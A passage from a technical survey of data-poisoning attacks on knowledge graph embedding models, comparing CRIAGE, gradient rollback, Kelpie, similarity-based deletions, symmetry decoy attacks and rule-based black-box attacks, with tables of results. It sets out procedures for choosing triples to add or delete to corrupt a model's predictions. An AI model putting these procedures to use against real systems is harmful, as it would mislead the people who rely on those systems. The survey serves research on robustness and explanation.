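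CRIAGE needs the embeddings, the training graph and the loss, plus the network's weights for ConvE, but not a record of training. Its formulas require a score that is linear in o, and TransE's score is not. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derive a version for TransE in an appendix but test only DistMult and ConvE.

### How well CRIAGE predicted retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the accuracy of the estimates with leave-one-out tests on the two small graphs, Nations and Kinship. For each of ten random targets, they ranked the candidates by the score change measured after retraining, and compared this ranking with the ranking from each estimate. For additions, the candidates were 200 random triples with the target's object. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

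| Ranking candidates by | Nations, deletions | Nations, additions | Kinship, deletions | Kinship, additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's current score | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Influence function without Hessian | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CRIAGE lost very little by considering only the object. Leaving out the Hessian hurt it far more, at least on Nations. A candidate's current score did not predict the effect of retraining, which is evidence against using that score in the Direct attack's benefit formula.

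These are favourable conditions for the estimate, however. The embeddings had only ten dimensions, and both graphs are very dense. An average entity is the object of 114 training triples in Nations and 39 in Kinship, compared with 19 in FB15k-237 and two in WN18RR. Deleting one triple therefore removes a much smaller share of these triples in Nations than in WN18RR. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not repeat the test on a sparse graph.

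They could not run the full influence function on larger graphs because it ran out of memory above ten dimensions and its running time grew with the square of the number of entities. Such growth would be expected from storing the whole Hessian, which Koh and Liang's method avoids. Bhardwaj and colleagues later ran influence functions on WN18RR and FB15k-237.

### CRIAGE as an attack

Pezeshkpour and colleagues added one false triple per target, using two strategies. CRIAGE-Add lowers the score of the true target, while CRIAGE-FT raises the score of the false answer that the model ranks just behind it. CRIAGE-Best combines them by picking whichever has the larger estimated effect. The table gives Hits@1 in per cent.

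| Model, graph and targets | Before | Random addition | CRIAGE-Add | CRIAGE-FT | CRIAGE-Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18, all | 93.1 | 91.1 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| ConvE, WN18, all | 93.3 | 90.1 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| DistMult, YAGO3-10, all | 37.0 | 34.9 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 26.9 |
| ConvE, YAGO3-10, all | 41.2 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| DistMult, WN18, uncertain | 100 | 90.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
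| ConvE, WN18, uncertain | 100 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| DistMult, YAGO3-10, uncertain | 100 | 87.6 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| ConvE, YAGO3-10, uncertain | 100 | 83.0 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 54.8 |

The "uncertain" targets are the 100 test triples that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins. The paper's introduction reports falls in Hits@1 of up to 27.3 per cent on WN18 and 50.7 per cent on YAGO3-10, both for these targets. Random additions alone lowered Hits@1 on the uncertain targets by 10 to 17 points. Over the whole test set, the largest falls were 15.2 and 10.1 points.

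Raising the score of a false answer worked better than lowering the score of the true one in nearly every case. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that a false triple has no evidence behind it, so its score is easier to change. Over the whole test set, the YAGO3-10 models lost fewer points than the WN18 models, and the researchers conclude that they are more robust. However, the YAGO3-10 models started much lower, and DistMult lost a larger share of its original Hits@1 on YAGO3-10 (27 per cent) than on WN18 (16 per cent).

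### Gradient rollback: subtracting what a triple did

Influence functions and CRIAGE reason from the finished model. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, instead keep a record while the model trains. Each training triple t gets a running total γ_t, which starts at zero. Whenever training takes a step on t, the method adds the resulting change in the parameters to the total:

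γ_t ← γ_t − α ∇L(t, θ)

where α is the size of the training step. After training, subtracting the total from the parameters gives an estimate of the model without t:

f(z; θ′) ≈ f(z; θ − γ_t)

The attacker needs no Hessian and no further training. The candidates are the triples that share an entity or a relation with the target, since only these can have an effect. This set is wider than the neighbourhood because it includes triples that share only the relation. In one example, the most influential triple for the prediction that Lycoming County uses the US dollar was the one that gives Delaware County's currency.

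However, γ_t records only the updates from t, not how the updates from the other triples would have changed without it. Suppose that θ is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, that each step moves it one tenth of the way towards the next number, and that it has settled near 3. Each step on the 6 then raises θ by about 0.3, and the steps on the 1 and the 2 lower it by about 0.2 and 0.1. θ barely moves overall, but the total recorded for the 6 grows by about 0.3 on every pass through the data. When that total reaches 1.5, subtracting it from 3 gives 1.5, the correct value of θ without the 6. Five passes later the estimate is 0, and it keeps falling. A shrinking step size slows the growth, but the estimate still depends on when training stops.

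Lawrence and colleagues prove that the expected error of gradient rollback is smaller than a known bound on the stability of stochastic gradient descent, the training procedure. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the bound limits how much the model's output can change when one triple is missing, so an estimate that always predicted no change would also have an error no larger than the bound. The bound also rises with the number of training steps. Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from experiments.

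Lawrence and colleagues deleted the triples that gradient rollback ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. They point out that earlier experiments by Koh and Liang and by Pezeshkpour and colleagues retrained from already trained parameters, which is an easier test. The table gives the percentage of targets for which the model's top answer changed. The figures in brackets are the results of deleting the same number of random candidates.

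| Graph and model | 1 deletion | 10 deletions | All triples with a positive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations, DistMult | 38 (18) | 83 (36) | 97 (70) |
| Nations, ComplEx | 38 (13) | 85 (47) | 99 (76) |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 38 (35) | 58 (45) | 85 (59) |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 65 (69) | 81 (70) | 91 (79) |

Gradient rollback clearly beat random deletion on Nations, but on FB15k-237 a single chosen deletion did about as well as a random one. Deleting one random triple out of 272,115 changed ComplEx's top answer for 69 per cent of the targets, even though Lawrence and colleagues had fixed the random seeds and the negative samples. This instability makes the effect of a single chosen deletion hard to detect from changes in the top answer. Chosen deletions did more often cause the answer's probability to fall at all, in 77 per cent of cases against 59 per cent for random deletions with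 DistMult, and 80 against 72 per cent with ComplEx. The last column involves about 2,900 deletions per target on FB15k-237, far more than any realistic attack could make.

Lawrence and colleagues also compared the probability that rollback predicted for each target with its probability after retraining, and described the correlation as rather high. This is weaker evidence than Pezeshkpour and colleagues' check, because some targets are much more probable than others before any deletion, so an estimate of no change might also correlate well. On Nations, limiting the length of the embeddings made the correlation stronger, as the theory predicts for more stable models.

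On Nations, deleting one triple chosen by gradient rollback changed 27 per cent of top answers, compared with 16 per cent for one chosen by CRIAGE. When Lawrence and colleagues restricted gradient rollback to triples with the same object as the target, it still changed 25 per cent. With ten deletions, the restricted version and CRIAGE each changed 68 per cent.

Besides the finished model, the attacker needs the training record. Lawrence and colleagues say this record holds three vectors per training triple and is about the size of the model. For FB15k-237, it is 55 times larger than the model because the graph has many more triples than entities, but it still takes only about 330 megabytes at 100 dimensions. The conditions on training are harder to meet. To obtain exact values, Lawrence and colleagues trained on one triple at a time, and they made only one pass over FB15k-237. Their DistMult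 model reached an MRR of 0.26, while Bhardwaj and colleagues' models reached at least 0.32. Lawrence and colleagues also used Adam, an optimiser whose steps carry over an average of earlier gradients, so part of each recorded change came from other triples. Bhardwaj and colleagues later withdrew their comparison with this method.

### Kelpie: retraining one entity

*Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) presents Kelpie, a method that does retrain, but only one vector at a time. Kelpie explains a prediction, such as Wales for (Penarth, located in, ?), by finding the facts whose removal would change it. An attacker can delete the same facts.

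1. It collects the training triples that contain Penarth and keeps the 20 whose other entity is closest to Wales in the graph.
2. It adds a copy of Penarth to the trained model, starts the copy at a random position and trains it on all of Penarth's triples. Every other parameter stays frozen.
3. It trains a second copy in the same way, but without the triple under test.
4. It compares the rank of Wales for the two copies. The difference is the estimated effect of the deletion. Using a copy as the baseline, instead of the original Penarth, cancels some of the noise from retraining.
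5. If no single triple lowers the rank far enough, it tests sets of two, three and then four.

Twenty triples can form 6,195 sets of up to four. Kelpie first tests the sets whose members had the largest individual effects, and becomes more likely to stop as the results get weaker. In practice, it trains a few dozen or a few hundred copies.

Because Kelpie tests sets of triples, it can handle redundant evidence that the other estimation methods miss when they rank triples one at a time. For Penarth, the Direct attack and CRIAGE both chose the triple that places the town in South Wales. Deleting it changed nothing, because other triples place Penarth in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan. Kelpie selected all three triples, and the model retrained without them no longer predicted Wales.

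To use Kelpie, an attacker needs the embeddings, any shared network weights and enough knowledge of the training procedure to train copies of entities. Kelpie requires no Hessian or training record and works with additive and multiplicative models. Its estimate becomes unreliable when a deletion affects the prediction through anything other than the copied entity. For example, deleting a triple between Penarth and Wales also changes the vector for Wales, which Kelpie keeps frozen. When the model predicts the object, Kelpie considers deleting only triples that contain the subject.

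Rossi and colleagues compared these deletions with those chosen by their own implementation of the Direct attack and an adapted version of the CRIAGE code. For each model and graph, they took 100 correct object predictions, deleted the triples chosen for all 100 at once and retrained the whole model. The table shows how far MRR fell from its starting value of 1.00.

| Graph and model | Direct | CRIAGE | Kelpie, 1 deletion | Kelpie, up to 4 | Average deletions in last case |
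|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.30 | – | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 3.8 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.70 | – | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 2.7 |

Kelpie did the most damage, but it also deleted more triples. Lonardi and colleagues argue that a larger effect does not make an explanation better if the explanation uses more triples. With one deletion each, the Direct attack lowered MRR further than Kelpie in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and graph that Rossi and colleagues tested. Retraining a copy of the entity is much closer to real retraining than a single gradient step is, yet it did not lead to better single deletions.

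CRIAGE did badly nearly everywhere, despite its near-perfect rankings on Nations and Kinship. Rossi and colleagues do not explain why. The sparser graphs may have contributed, and so may the sign in the deletion formula, if the code uses the same sign. It could also matter that CRIAGE, as originally defined, can delete only triples with the same object as the target. Many WN18RR predictions depend on the reversed triple (o, r, s), which this rule excludes because its object is s. However, Rossi and colleagues describe CRIAGE's candidates as triples whose object is either of the target's entities, which would include the reversed triple.

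Kelpie can also choose facts to add that promote a false prediction. It looks for facts about one entity that, when copied to another, make the model give both the same answer. For example, adding the false triple (Xi Jinping, president of, USA) might make the model predict that he is American. Rossi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 false predictions per model and graph. With ComplEx, the false answer rose to first place in 83 per cent of cases on WN18RR and 86 per cent on YAGO3-10, usually after a single addition. On FB15k-237 it rose to first place in 38 per cent of cases, with an average of 2.5 additions.

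The Direct attack, adapted to the same task, came close to Kelpie on ComplEx but not on ConvE, where it succeeded in 37 per cent of cases on WN18RR, compared with 83 per cent for Kelpie. Rossi and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the scoring functions. In ComplEx, the gradient with respect to the subject's embedding is the same whatever the embedding's value, so one step in a fixed direction gives a reliable estimate, but in ConvE the gradient changes as the embedding moves.

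## Attacks that use similarity and relation patterns

Influence functions and Kelpie estimate what retraining would do to the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, deleting the training triple that is most similar to the target according to the trained model. They took the idea from instance attribution, the study of which training examples a prediction depends on. In another paper from 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues used the embeddings to choose a wrong answer that competes with the target, then added triples that promote it.

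### Comparing features and comparing gradients

To compare triples, the attacker describes each one by a feature vector h(t), which is the scoring function without its last step:

| Model | Feature vector h(t) for t = (s, r, o) |
|---|---|
| DistMult | s∘r∘o |
| ComplEx | Re(s∘r∘ō) |
| ConvE | g(s, r)∘o |
| TransE | −(s + r − o) |

For a target z and a candidate x, Bhardwaj and colleagues measure similarity in three ways:

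- dot product: h(z) · h(x)
- cosine: h(z) · h(x) / (‖h(z)‖ ‖h(x)‖)
- Euclidean: −‖h(z) − h(x)‖

The attacker computes one of these for every triple that shares an entity with the target and deletes the triple with the highest value.

The gradient attacks use the same three formulas but replace h(t) with ∇L(t, θ̂), the gradient of the triple's loss with respect to the model's parameters. The dot-product version is the influence-function estimate without the Hessian, except that it uses the gradient of the target's loss, not the gradient of its score.

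An attacker can compute feature similarity from the embeddings alone, except for ConvE, which also requires the network's weights. Gradient similarity additionally requires knowing the loss, including how the model's owner generates corrupted triples.

The DistMult example used for the Direct attack shows how the measures can give different results. In that example, s was (1, 3) and r∘o was (1, 0.5), so the target's feature vector is (1, 1.5). The table compares this vector with those of the two earlier candidates and the reversed triple (o, r, s), which may also be in the graph if the relation is symmetric.

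| Candidate | Features | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| Second | (0, 6) | 9 | 0.83 | 4.61 |
| Reversed target | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 | 0 |

The dot product selects the second candidate because its vector is long. Cosine and Euclidean distance select the reversed triple. They always do in DistMult, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the features. In ComplEx, a triple and its reverse have equal feature vectors if the relation's vector has no imaginary part. For a symmetric relation, these attacks therefore mostly delete the reversed triple if the graph contains it.

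### What single deletions achieved

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the attacks on all four models, deleting one triple for each top-ranked target and then retraining with the same settings. They compared the attacks with random deletion, the Direct attack, CRIAGE, gradient rollback and influence functions. The table gives MRR after retraining, from a starting value of 1.00. "Random" means deleting a random triple that shares an entity with the target.

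| Graph and model | Random | Direct | Features, dot | Features, cosine | Gradients, dot | Gradients, cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
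| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Results for Euclidean distance were within 0.06 of those for cosine.

Comparing gradients did not generally work better than comparing embeddings. With cosine similarity, embeddings did at least as well as gradients in seven of the eight combinations. Most of the differences are too small to rely on without repeated training runs, and the large one for TransE on WN18RR is based on only 15 targets.

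The exception is ConvE on WN18RR, where deletions chosen by features did no better than random ones, while deletions chosen by gradients reduced MRR by about 80 per cent. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that ConvE's features are less useful because they come from a deeper network. A more specific explanation may lie in their training procedure, which trained each model to predict o from (s, r) and s from (o, r) without a separate vector for the inverse relation. If ConvE used the same network for both tasks, a triple and its reverse would involve the same two tasks, so their losses and gradients would be identical, but their feature vectors, g(s, r)∘o and g(o, r)∘s, would still differ. The gradient attacks would then find the reversed triple easily, and the feature attacks could miss it.

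Examples from ComplEx also suggest that reversed triples matter. *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) lists the target whose rank changed most for each of seven attacks on WN18RR. All seven attacks had deleted the reverse of the target. For example, WordNet links the noun "level" to the verb "tear down" as derivationally related forms. When the cosine attack deleted the link in the other direction, the target fell by almost 40,000 places in a graph of about 40,000 entities.

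Such a deletion fails when other triples provide the same evidence. Deleting the link from "passion" to "love" left the rank of the reverse link unchanged, which Bhardwaj attributes to links between other senses of the two words. On FB15k-237, the cosine attack targeted J. K. Rowling's story credit for *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* by deleting her story credit for *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, again without effect. The two films share a cast, genres and award nominations, so the model had plenty of other evidence for the target triple.

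The attacks were much less effective on FB15k-237, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to its larger neighbourhoods. Most of the loss in MRR there may come from retraining the model rather than from the choice of triples. Deleting at most 100 of the graph's 272,115 triples at random reduced DistMult's MRR to 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the cosine attack. Retraining alone can displace answers that one training run happened to rank first, a problem that a later test protocol corrects.

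### Costs, baselines and the 62 per cent claim

Influence functions took far longer than the similarity attacks and did no more damage. The table gives the time in seconds needed to choose deletions for 100 DistMult targets.

| Attack | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Direct | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| CRIAGE | 2.2 | 75 |
| Features, cosine | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Gradients, cosine | 9.5 | 141 |
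| Influence function | 4,752 | 4,750 |

The influence function needs one pass through the training data per target, which took about 79 minutes for all 100 targets. For ConvE on FB15k-237, it took almost five hours. Gradient similarity slows down on denser graphs because the attacker computes a separate gradient for each neighbour. Feature similarity compares a target's features with those of all its neighbours in one batch.

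The Hessian made surprisingly little difference, given that the estimates Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed without it ranked candidates poorly on Nations. But an attacker who makes only one deletion needs the best candidate, not an accurate ranking of all of them. The approximation may also have contributed, because Bhardwaj and colleagues added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and a large constant would bring the estimate closer to a plain dot product of gradients.

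They claim in their abstract that the new attacks improve the loss in MRR by up to 62 per cent over the baselines, but they don't explain how they calculated this. Their largest gain over the strongest earlier attack is 58 percentage points, for ComplEx on WN18RR, where MRR fell by 72 per cent instead of 14. Compared with random deletions near the target, the gain is 62 points for DistMult but 65 for ConvE. On FB15k-237, the new attacks gained at most 6 points over the strongest earlier one, and on TransE the Direct attack was slightly better than the new attacks on both graphs.

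CRIAGE failed on ConvE because its Hessian was not invertible. On DistMult, it reduced MRR on WN18RR to 0.73, which was more damage than random deletion did but less than the cosine attack did. CRIAGE assumes a binary cross-entropy loss, which the main experiment did not use. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained DistMult with that loss, the gap between the two attacks widened, with an MRR of 0.67 for CRIAGE and 0.12 for cosine.

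Their comparison with gradient rollback contained a software error. In Bhardwaj's corrected figures, gradient rollback still performs about as well as random deletion or worse, for example 0.92 for DistMult on WN18RR. She suggests that the method ignores the target, but Lawrence and colleagues describe it differently. Her other explanation, that it probably works only when the model is trained on one triple at a time, is more convincing.

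### From an influential triple to an added one

An attacker can turn a deletion into an addition by keeping the influential triple and adding a copy with one entity replaced. Suppose the target is (Karl, works with, Joe), and the most influential triple is (Karl, deposits, Account A), which records that Karl pays money into an account linked to Joe. The attacker replaces Account A with the entity whose embedding is least similar to it, for example Account B, and adds (Karl, deposits, Account B). This should weaken the influence of the original triple. "Least similar" means the lowest cosine similarity for multiplicative models and the greatest Euclidean distance for TransE.

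This requires only one comparison per entity instead of a search through millions of possible triples. However, the attacker never estimates how the new triple will affect the target, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that additions were much weaker than deletions. On WN18RR, the best additions reduced MRR to between 0.86 and 0.89 for the three multiplicative models, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for random additions. On FB15k-237, the best additions reduced MRR by only 0.02 to 0.04 more than the better of two random baselines.

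None of the triples that the attacks chose to add did better against TransE on WN18RR than random triples near the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that most of the targets were hierarchical facts, such as one thing being part of another, and that the most influential triple for a target usually had the same relation. Deleting that triple breaks the hierarchy, but adding a copy of it with a different entity gives the model another hierarchical link that it can still use to predict the target.

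### Promoting a decoy

A target also falls in the ranking if another answer rises above it. In their paper on relation patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues call this competing answer a decoy. For a target (s, r, o), the decoy on the object side is (s, r, o′), and on the subject side it is (s′, r, o). The attacker can't simply add the decoy to the graph, because it would then join the filter set and no longer count in the ranking. Instead, the attacker adds other triples from which the model should infer the decoy, using one of three patterns:

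| Pattern | Rule | Triples to add for the decoy (s, r, o′) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) implies (y, r, x) | (o′, r, s) |
| Inversion | (x, r′, y) implies (y, r, x) | (o′, r′, s) |
| Composition | (x, r₁, y) and (y, r₂, z) imply (x, r, z) | (s, r₁, e) and (e, r₂, o′) |

Bhardwaj illustrates the symmetry attack with the same target, (Karl, works with, Joe). The attacker chooses Alice as the competing answer, so the decoy is (Karl, works with, Alice). The attacker then adds (Alice, works with, Karl).

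Suppose a DistMult model has the vector (1, 2) for Karl, (1, 1) for "works with", (1, 1) for Joe and (1, 0) for Alice. Joe scores 1 + 2 = 3 and Alice scores 1, so Joe ranks first. The added triple is the reverse of the decoy, so it also scores 1. Retraining raises this score. If it moves Alice to (2, 1) and leaves the other vectors unchanged, both the added triple and the decoy score 2 + 2 = 4. Alice overtakes Joe, and his reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. The attacker then repeats this on the subject side, choosing a competitor to Karl and adding a triple from Joe to that person.

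### How the embeddings choose the relation and the decoy

For symmetry, the attack adds a triple with the target's own relation, so it doesn't have to choose one. For inversion, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that in a multiplicative model, multiplying a subject by a relation r approximately gives the object. Multiplying the object by the inverse relation r′ should then return the subject, so r∘r′ should be close to a vector of ones. In an additive model, r + r′ should be close to zero. For composition, they look for the pair of relations whose product r₁∘r₂, or sum r₁ + r₂ in TransE, is closest to r.

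The formula for choosing an inverse in multiplicative models doesn't quite match this reasoning. As printed, it selects the relation whose dot product with r is closest to 1. But the experiments use 200-dimensional embeddings, so two vectors whose entry-by-entry product is all ones have a dot product of 200, not 1.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways to choose the decoy:

- Cosine distance selects the entity whose embedding is least similar to the one it replaces.
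- Rank selects the wrong answer just below the target, because a small change might be enough to lift it past.
- Soft truth selects the decoy that most clearly breaks the pattern. If b is the probability that the model gives the triple to be added and d is the decoy's, the attacker minimises bd − b + 1.

The soft-truth value is low when the model gives the added triple a high plausibility score, b, and the decoy a low one, d. For example, b = 0.8 and d = 0.1 give 0.28. In a symmetry attack on DistMult, however, b and d are always equal, so the formula becomes b² − b + 1. This is lowest at b = 0.5, so the attacker selects the decoy with the score closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.

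Composition also requires an intermediate entity e, which the attacker chooses with a similar formula. The added triples can be bizarre. One attack on the prediction that the actor Mila Kunis is female adds triples in which she appeared in a film called "Autism" and Autism has its headquarters in the town of "Male".

### Results of the relation-pattern attacks

The targets were all test triples that the victim ranked in the top ten, between 1,195 and 1,369 on WN18RR and between 3,342 and 5,359 on FB15k-237. The attacks could add two triples per target, or four for composition, so a symmetry attack could enlarge the WN18RR training set by about 3 per cent. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those for 100 deletions. The table gives MRR on the targets for the most damaging of the three ways to choose a decoy.

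| Graph and model | Before | Random | Direct | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
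| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry had the lowest or joint-lowest MRR in all eight combinations. Its advantage was large only for the multiplicative models on WN18RR. To two decimal places, it tied with the Direct attack for TransE on WN18RR and for ComplEx on FB15k-237.

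Hits@1 fell much further than MRR. For ComplEx on WN18RR, Hits@1 dropped from 0.84 to 0.24. This would happen if most of the correct answers fell only to second place, behind the decoy, which lowers their reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5.

Inversion attacks had little effect, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to WN18RR and FB15k-237 having no inverse relations for a model to learn. When they repeated the test on WN18, which still has inverse relations, inversion was the strongest attack on ComplEx. It reduced MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, while symmetry reduced it to 0.89. Symmetry remained the strongest attack on the other three models.

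Composition backfired against TransE on WN18RR. It raised the targets' MRR from 0.36 to 0.53, and the decoys improved too. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the added triples taught TransE a pattern missing from the original graph, which improved its predictions in general.

Bhardwaj also compared decoy attacks with entity replacement on ComplEx, using two additions per target for both. On WN18RR, the symmetry attack reduced MRR to 0.56, compared with 0.75 for the best replacement attack. On FB15k-237, the figures were 0.51 and 0.54. She suggests that decoys work better because they are designed to change the target's rank, while entity replacement is designed to change only its score. The symmetry attack took about 3 seconds to choose additions for all DistMult targets on WN18RR and about 10 seconds on FB15k-237.

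### Why symmetry worked on every model

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the success of symmetry-based attacks to the scoring functions of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, which they say give a triple and its reverse equal or similar scores. DistMult always gives the two equal scores, but ComplEx does so only when the relation's vector is real, which tends to happen when the model is trained on a symmetric relation.

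ConvE's formula has no such symmetry, but the training procedure could again be responsible. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same two-way training without inverse relations in this paper. If ConvE handled both directions with one network, training on (Alice, works with, Karl) would include predicting Alice from Karl and "works with", which is the same prediction the decoy depends on.

The attack works differently in TransE. The added triple (o′, r, s) pulls s towards o′ + r, whereas the decoy requires o′ to be near s + r. Both are possible only if r is close to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore attribute the damage to the displacement of s, which changes the target's score. On WN18RR, choosing the decoy by cosine distance reduced MRR from 0.36 to 0.24, but choosing it by soft truth raised MRR to 0.57.

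The attack can work even when the relation isn't symmetric in reality. In an attack on the WordNet fact that one sense of "date" is a kind of month, one of the two added triples was the claim that a month is a kind of week. The target still fell by more than 13,000 places. Bhardwaj notes that the target had only 11 neighbouring triples, so the model had little other evidence.

### What the attacker could do without the model

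A symmetry attack needs little access to the victim model. The attacker already knows the target's relation and can write the reversed triple once a decoy is chosen, so only the choice of decoy uses the model. Score access would be enough to choose a decoy by rank or soft truth, while cosine distance requires only the entity embeddings.

An attacker could also find relation patterns by counting. If (y, r, x) is usually in the graph whenever (x, r′, y) is, then r′ is probably the inverse of r. The attacker could find compositions similarly, by counting how often two-step paths connect the same entities as r. Bhardwaj notes that later researchers mined such rules directly from the graph.

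Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test symmetry attacks with randomly chosen decoys. Their random baseline adds arbitrary triples near the target, so their results don't show how much the attack gains from using the model to choose a decoy. For the multiplicative models on WN18RR, all three ways of choosing a decoy reduced MRR to between 0.56 and 0.67, well below the 0.84 to 0.90 for random additions, and none was best for every model. In these cases, adding the reversed triple may therefore matter more than the choice of decoy.

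## Black-box attacks that use only the training data

The patterns that an attacker can find by counting triples are often the ones that a KGE model learns. For example, if the graph lists most people born in Japanese cities as Japanese nationals, a model trained on it has probably learned this regularity. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) uses such regularities to choose which triple to delete. Some later attacks use a language model to choose the triple, and others use rules to lower performance over the whole test set.

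### Finding the rule behind a prediction

The attacker first runs AnyBURL, a program that learns rules from a knowledge graph. Betz and colleagues limit it to three types of rule. In the table, h is the relation the rule predicts; X, Y and Z can be any entities; and e₁ and e₂ are specific entities.

| Rule type | Form | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relation implies another | (X, r, Y) implies (X, h, Y) | If Y is a related form of X, then X is a related form of Y | 0.92 |
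| Two-step path | (X, r₁, Z) and (Z, r₂, Y) imply (X, h, Y) | Someone born in a place has the nationality of the country where it lies | 0.76 |
| Fixed entities | (X, r, e₂) implies (X, h, e₁) | A nutrient of milk is also a nutrient of cheese | 0.86 |

Subject and object can swap places in any of these triples, as in the "related form" example. The triples before "implies" or "imply" form the rule's body. Betz and colleagues leave out longer paths because earlier research suggested that KGE models may not represent them well.

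A rule's confidence is the fraction of its predictions that are correct. If the body of the nationality rule holds for 100 pairs of a person and a country, and the graph lists the matching nationality for 76 of them, the rule's confidence is 0.76. Some of the other 24 pairs may also be correct, since the graph is incomplete, but they still count against the rule. Taken literally, the definition also ignores the number of predictions, so a rule that makes two predictions and gets both right has a higher confidence than one that gets 990 out of 1,000 right. Some rules can make only a few predictions, such as the cheese rule, which is limited to the number of nutrients listed for milk.

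To attack the prediction that Miyuki Sawashiro has Japanese nationality, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Learn the rules, which takes one run of AnyBURL per graph.
2. Put Sawashiro and Japan in place of X and Y in each rule, and keep the rules whose body triples are all in the training graph. For a two-step rule, this means searching for an entity that can serve as Z. Tokyo works for the nationality rule, because the graph states that Sawashiro was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is located in Japan.
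3. Select the rule with the highest confidence, which here is the nationality rule at 0.76.
4. Delete the triple in its body or, if there are two, one of them at random.

The random choice can matter because deleting Sawashiro's birthplace affects only the evidence for her, while deleting Tokyo's location stops the rule from working for everyone born there. Betz and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of deletion.

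Neither deletion is likely to change the prediction, because the graph also records that Sawashiro is a Japanese voice actor and lives in Tokyo, and other rules can derive her nationality from these facts. Betz and colleagues found this evidence by repeating the attack while hiding the triples they had already deleted. An attacker allowed to make several deletions per target could use the same procedure to remove the evidence, but the experiments allowed only one edit per target.

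The method is a simple form of abductive reasoning, which looks for facts that would explain an observation, given a set of general rules. A full search would also consider explanations that apply several rules in sequence, and would judge each by its weakest rule. If one rule with a confidence of 0.9 implied that Sawashiro lives in Japan, and another with 0.9 derived her nationality from that, this chain would be a better explanation than the birthplace rule. The attack applies only one rule at a time, so it would miss this chain. Betz and colleagues accept this limitation because the full search would take too much computation.

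Learning the rules took 100 seconds, and choosing a deletion and an addition then took about 0.05 seconds per target. Once it had learned the rules, the attack was slightly slower than comparing the victim's embeddings and faster than comparing its gradients. It did about as much damage as the best white-box attacks on the same targets.

### Adding a triple without the model

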